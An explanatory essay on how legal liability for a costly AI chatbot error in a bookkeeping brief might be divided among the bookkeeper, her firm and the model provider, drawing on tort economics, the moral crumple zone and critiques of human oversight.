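As the law stands, a client who lost $30,000 over a wrong debt figure would most likely get the money from the bookkeeper's firm, and the firm would get almost nothing from the provider. This result comes from contracts and old rules about financial loss, and nobody chose it as the best way to reduce wrong briefs. Whether it is a good result depends partly on whether responsibility is meant to compensate the client, blame someone for careless work, or give somebody a reason to prevent the next error. These aims can require holding different people responsible.

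### The user knows what the work is for

Unlike anyone at the provider, the bookkeeper knows that her client will use the debt figures to decide whom to supply on credit. She is also the last person who can stop the brief. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a paper about academics who write peer reviews with AI, bases responsibility on whether the person submitting the work understands it. A reviewer may use a criticism that a model wrote if she has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from her own understanding. A record of which sentences came from AI isn't enough, because it can't show whether the reviewer understood them. By the same standard, the bookkeeper shouldn't send the brief unless she can tell her client where each figure came from.

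People also take less care when someone else bears the loss. According to Qi and Wang, Bastani and Cachon showed in 2025 that more reliable AI can make it harder to reward people for being vigilant.

But an employee cannot pay more than she has, a point that Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made about liability in general in 1986. If the bookkeeper has savings of $3,000, she can pay only a tenth of a $30,000 claim. In the earlier calculation of checking time, someone who bore a tenth of the cost had no reason to check at all.

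Motivation doesn't help with errors she can't find, either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on reviewing AI output, notes that even motivated reviewers can review only a limited amount of work, and that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of errors when errors are rare. Negligence law sets another limit, because a user is liable only for harm she could have foreseen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to send an email. She can foresee that it will write and send one, so she might be responsible if the email is defamatory. But the agent may make hundreds of other decisions after a single prompt. This limit hardly helps the bookkeeper, since anyone can foresee a wrong figure in a chatbot's draft.

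### The firm sets the terms of the work

One argument for holding the firm responsible is that it chooses the tool, sets the deadline and takes the fee. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told NTIA that regulators should focus on whoever deploys an algorithm, because deployers make the most important decisions about its effects on society.

One of those decisions is how much work to accept. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easier to develop. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency approves one and a half times as many harmful applications as before, without any reviewer becoming careless. The owner can turn work away, which an employee usually can't do.

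*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for software teams, warns that a person in the workflow may see too little, get involved too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it. The firm controls most of these conditions. The warning also applies to a bookkeeper who gets a draft to check ten minutes before the deadline.

Employers are already liable for most mistakes their staff make at work. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, consider treating AI agents the same way. A company that replaced a clerk with an agent would then be liable for the agent's mistakes, as it was for the clerk's. It couldn't blame the agent's "autonomy", and it would have one less reason to replace the clerk.

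A twelve-person firm has more money than its bookkeeper but doesn't know much more about the model. It can pay for an extra half-hour of checking, but it can't find out why last week's update made the model confuse fiscal years. The argument for holding the firm responsible is therefore much more convincing when the alternative is its employee than when it is the provider.

### The provider can fix a fault for everyone

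A provider can see that thousands of users are correcting the same mistake, and one change to the model reaches all of them. The provider can also spread a loss across its users. In 1944, after a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure against such injuries and pass the cost on to the public. Nguyen and colleagues think this reasoning applies to most AI companies. A $30,000 loss could close a small firm, but divided among 50,000 users it comes to 60 cents each.

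*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) makes a similar argument about legal advice from AI. People without legal training can't judge the advice, and the few who get bad advice bear the whole loss, so the provider has less reason to improve. The paper proposes liability insurance that would compensate those users, with premiums based on how well the system performs.

Making the provider pay for losses works less well for a general chatbot than for a bottle or a specialised legal service, because the chatbot's provider rarely knows what a wrong figure will cost. If it had to pay for every loss, it would have to charge students for the risk of bookkeepers' losses or forbid business use. The provider also learns from corrections only if users make them in the chat, so it learns nothing when a bookkeeper fixes a figure in her own document.

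Some faults cannot be fully fixed. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that, for a model that can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. For some rules, such as a ban on false statements of arithmetic, no such algorithm exists. The proof rules out a general promise that a chatbot will never say anything false. It has little bearing on the nine figures in the brief, which a program could compare with the filings, and it sets no minimum on how often a filter fails in practice. Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a particular use instead of promising perfection, and they reject the impossibility of perfection as an excuse for avoiding responsibility.

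### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi sought to minimise the total cost of accidents, of preventing them and of running the legal system. He argued that a loss should therefore fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party will compare the cost of prevention with the expected loss and choose the smaller, without a court having to decide who behaved badly.

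Lawyers now apply the idea to AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a paper on insuring the largest developers, calls it the "least cost avoider". Its author has argued for strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. The proposed liability would be capped and would cover only a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, not errors such as a wrong debt figure.

The rule gives opposite answers in these two cases, which use invented numbers.

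A provider can spend $100,000 to stop its chatbot from inventing citations. If it doesn't, 50,000 users each spend $2.50 worth of time a week checking for invented ones, which adds up to $125,000 a week, or $6.5 million a year. The fix would save users more than it costs the provider in under six days. Even if the provider had to repeat it for five new models a year, it would spend one-thirteenth of what the users spend.

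The fix costs $2 per user, so users ought to be happy to pay for it. But they can't easily tell whether the provider has made it, and a provider that disclaims responsibility for wrong answers saves nothing by making it. Liability would give the provider a reason to make the fix, but users save time only if they know they can stop checking. If the fix removes 95 percent of invented citations and careful users keep searching for the rest, fewer errors get through, but checking still costs $125,000 a week. For users to stop checking, the provider would have to publish a test result they could trust.

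The chatbot writes that the client can reclaim the sales tax on an invoice if the customer never pays. Whether this is true depends on how the business is registered, and the chatbot has no record of this client's registration. Suppose the question comes up in four briefs a year, and one of the four drafts is wrong and would cost the client $500. The bookkeeper can check the client's status in two minutes, so four checks at $50 an hour cost less than $7 a year. The provider could make the chatbot ask about registration, but the bookkeeper would still have to supply the answer. The firm might do even better by writing each client's tax status at the top of that client's file.

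The costs are rarely this clear. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested in 1972 that courts should ask which party can best compare the costs and act on the comparison. A court can then leave that party to work out the exact costs. For the citations, that party is still the provider, which can count them across all its users.

### Errors that both sides can reduce

Many errors have no single cheapest avoider, because the best result requires some care from both sides. Shavell analysed such cases in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a chatbot sometimes takes a figure from the wrong fiscal year. The provider can show the year and page number beside each figure, and the bookkeeper can compare the figures with the filings. The following costs per brief are invented:

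| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Only the provider | $1 | $20 | $21 |
| Only the bookkeeper | $10 | $12 | $22 |
| Both | $7 | $4 | $11 |

In the last row, checking costs the bookkeeper only $6 because the page numbers save her time.

If the provider has to pay for every error no matter what the user does, the user has no reason to check, and the total cost is $21. If the user bears every loss, the provider has no reason to spend the $1, and the total cost is $22.

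A negligence rule does better. The provider pays for losses only if it left out the page numbers, so it adds them, because the $1 cost is far less than the losses it would otherwise have to cover. The bookkeeper then bears any remaining loss. Her cost is $20 if she doesn't check and $10, including her time, if she does, so she checks. With the provider's $1, the total is $11.

Strict liability can also lead to the $11 total if the provider is not liable when the bookkeeper failed to check. The bookkeeper then spends $6 on checking to avoid a $20 loss, and the provider adds the page numbers because they reduce the cost of the errors it must pay for from $12 to $4. The two rules differ in who bears the remaining $4. Whoever bears it has a reason to use or sell the tool less for unsuitable work. Shavell showed that none of the usual liability rules gives both the user and the provider that reason.

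His result depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is and being able to tell who took it. A court can easily see page numbers, but it can't tell whether someone spent half an hour with the filings unless the firm keeps a record.

The defence can also be harsh. Nguyen and colleagues explain that under the traditional American rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is 1 percent at fault for a $100,000 injury gets nothing, while under comparative negligence the victim gets $99,000. A 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions divides fault proportionally between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases.

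### The moral crumple zone

Dividing fault by each party's ability to prevent harm works only if courts and the public can tell who had that ability. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that they often misjudge this, blaming a person who had limited control over an automated system. The misplaced blame protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

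One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level, so the operators relied on another reading, which misled them into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had ignored a recurring clog for weeks, and the designers had left out the gauge.

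She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver was at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame, but Uber had given her the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself.

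*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to current AI. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug, the hospital may blame the nurse who failed to catch the error, while the chatbot's provider disclaims responsibility for any later harm.

Nguyen and colleagues found some experimental support for Elish. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of harm involving AI, and about 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company offering the AI. Many participants had scaled up everyone's share. After allowing for this, the user or victim still gained blame in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 percent.

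The participants did take ability into account, however. When they thought one party had a greater duty and capacity to prevent the harm than another, they assigned it at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, compared with about 58 percent if they had assigned the shares at random. They worked alone online, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other.

The bookkeeper has little in common with the operators at Three Mile Island if she has the filings and half an hour to read them, but more if the owner gives her twenty briefs to sign by five o'clock.

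### Oversight as an excuse for a flawed tool

Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can itself cause harm. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make flawed tools look acceptable, which lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm those tools cause. For example, an agency might reject a tool that wrongly flags many families for investigation, but accept the same tool if a caseworker has to approve each result.

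*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes evidence for the first flaw, an experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. Overseers may also lack time. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that the people who review Gmail account closures have many cases and a tight schedule.

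Green would shift the burden to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could then adopt the tool only after public review and democratic approval. A bookkeeping firm has no public to consult, but it could follow the first step by planting errors in drafts to test whether its staff catch them before it relies on their checks.

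Both critiques rest on an old principle in ethics, that nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies it to AI by requiring that the system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. Taken alone, the principle would let a firm escape responsibility by buying a tool that nobody there can test. It makes more sense to ask who chose to rely on the tool knowing that nobody could check it, since that person could have refused.

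Gaube and colleagues accept that some oversight isn't humanly possible. Their reply to critics like Green rests on the conditions for effective oversight described earlier, which could look like this for the bookkeeper:

| Condition | Met | Not met |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | She has the filings | The provider changed the model without notice |
| She can detect the signs | Each figure has a page number | The draft omits a loan, which leaves nothing to notice |
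| She can interpret them | She knows that one company's year ends in June | The draft contains a legal opinion |
| She is able to act | She may hold the brief back | Only the owner may delay it |
| Acting is feasible | She has half an hour | She has twenty briefs to sign by five o'clock |

If any condition fails, holding her responsible will do little to prevent the error. The table also shows who should act, because the firm can fix the problems in the last two rows and the provider can fix at least the one in the first.

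The conditions don't fully answer Green, who could reply that few workplaces will meet them. Gaube and colleagues concede that people are bad at long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward quick approval. They applied their framework to four uses of AI, but only on paper, and did not measure whether people caught more errors. In the hiring example, they found that two official overseers might each leave the problem to the other. A firm that adds a second reader should therefore specify which figures each person has to check.

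### A model of penalties for failed oversight

Another way to make oversight real is to attach money to it. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) models contractual penalties for AI-assisted work that goes wrong. These are sums that a firm promises its client when it sells work with a competent human behind the AI, rather than fines on the person who checks the work.

A client can't tell from a finished brief whether anyone competent was responsible for it. A firm's promise to pay a large enough penalty for proven errors can serve as evidence, because a firm without such a person would expect to lose too much money. If an error costs the client v and the client can prove it with probability θ, the penalty must be at least v/θ to cover the loss on average. For a $30,000 loss and a 51 percent chance of proof, the minimum penalty is about $59,000. The chance of proof is lower when the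 drafting and checking AIs share an underlying model, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties larger than the loss, but English courts have enforced them since 2015 if the penalties protect a legitimate interest and aren't out of all proportion to it. In Bauer's model this test becomes circular, because courts recognise an interest in human backup only if large penalties can distinguish firms that have it, and penalties can do this only if clients expect courts to enforce them.

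With the values Bauer chose for England, expectations settle either at the loss itself or at four times the loss, and the dividing line is 1.77 times the loss. Suppose insurers withdraw cover for AI errors, so that firms can credibly promise only 1.5 times the loss. Expectations recover if the cover returns after one period, but not if it returns after three, because by then they have fallen below the dividing line.

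The model's main assumption is untested. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest, and a single ruling against it could undo the result in the country where it was made. The figure of four comes from a dispute over a default interest rate. Firms could also word their contracts to avoid the rules on penalties, which would limit the damage to the cost of drafting them. Bauer runs a compliance firm, which might benefit if companies worried more about proving their oversight.

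The model doesn't apply where someone can verify the work by a fixed procedure, such as looking up a debt figure in a filing. It also allows a firm only two choices, maintaining backup or abandoning it, so it can't be used to predict whether a penalty would make the bookkeeper check for twelve minutes instead of three.

### Five failures and each party's share

Some writers would divide responsibility the way cloud computing suppliers and their customers divide security tasks. In a 2025 article for ISACA, an association of IT auditors and governance professionals, ShanShan Pa compares the model's provider to a carmaker, the company that builds a product on the model to a dealer or rental firm, and the user to the driver. The carmaker has to make the car safe and supply a manual, the dealer maintains it and sets rental terms, and the driver is responsible for how she drives.

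The comparison is useful for listing tasks, but the user's role in it is harder than it seems. Drivers pass a test and can see the road. Pa's "driver" is the AI user, who has to check that the output is accurate and that it infringes no one's intellectual property. The bookkeeper can do only the first with any confidence.

This table divides responsibility by what each party could have known and done. It describes what would be reasonable, which differs in places from current law.

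| Failure | Bookkeeper | Firm | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong figure that the filings would have exposed | Some, if she had time to check | Most | Little, but more for a common fault it could fix cheaply (disputed) |
| Use outside the tool's purpose | Most, if she ignored a clear rule | Most, if it set no rule | Some, if it encouraged or knowingly tolerated the use (disputed) |
| A leak of the client's data | Some, if she broke the firm's rules (disputed) | Some, for its choice of account and its rules | Most, if its own system leaked the data |
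| Withdrawal of the tool | Little, beyond keeping copies | Most, for having a fallback | Some, for notice and time to export data (disputed) |
| A fault that the provider knew about and hid | None | Little, unless ordinary tests would have found it (disputed) | Nearly all |

Providers would dispute their share of responsibility for a wrong figure, since their terms leave that risk with users. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of the terms for AI coding tools, notes that the AI coding service Replit also disclaims liability for losses from errors. Traynor's argument would give the provider a much larger share. Calabresi's rule falls between these positions because the provider's share would depend on whether the fault is more like the invented citations or the tax status.

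Disputes over responsibility for misuse are about what the provider knew. NTIA recommends that developers tell deployers what a system is for, and that deployers report back on its actual effects. If a provider learns from these reports that thousands of firms use its chatbot for a forbidden purpose, the ban in its terms is a weaker defense than it would be if the provider hadn't known.

People who start from the same view of a data leak can still disagree widely about who is at fault. One case in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues concerned a leaked manuscript. Three participants each began by giving the company behind the AI 40 percent of the fault, the user 35 percent, the AI 15 percent and the victim 10 percent. Once they could no longer blame the AI, they gave the company 55, 47 and 30 percent. The third participant moved all of the AI's share, and some of the company's, to the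 user and the victim.

Few people would expect a provider to keep every model running forever, so the dispute over withdrawing a model is mostly about how much notice the provider could have given.

When a fault is hidden, it also matters who the client can collect from. Suppose a court finds the provider 90 percent and the firm 10 percent responsible for the $30,000 loss. If each pays only its own share, the client gets $3,000 from the firm and has to pursue the provider for the rest. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the full amount from either one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this rule for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. It protects the client, but a firm that paid the full amount would have to recover $27,000 from the provider. The provider's terms might limit that claim to $3,600, unless a court treated hiding the fault as wilful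 misconduct.
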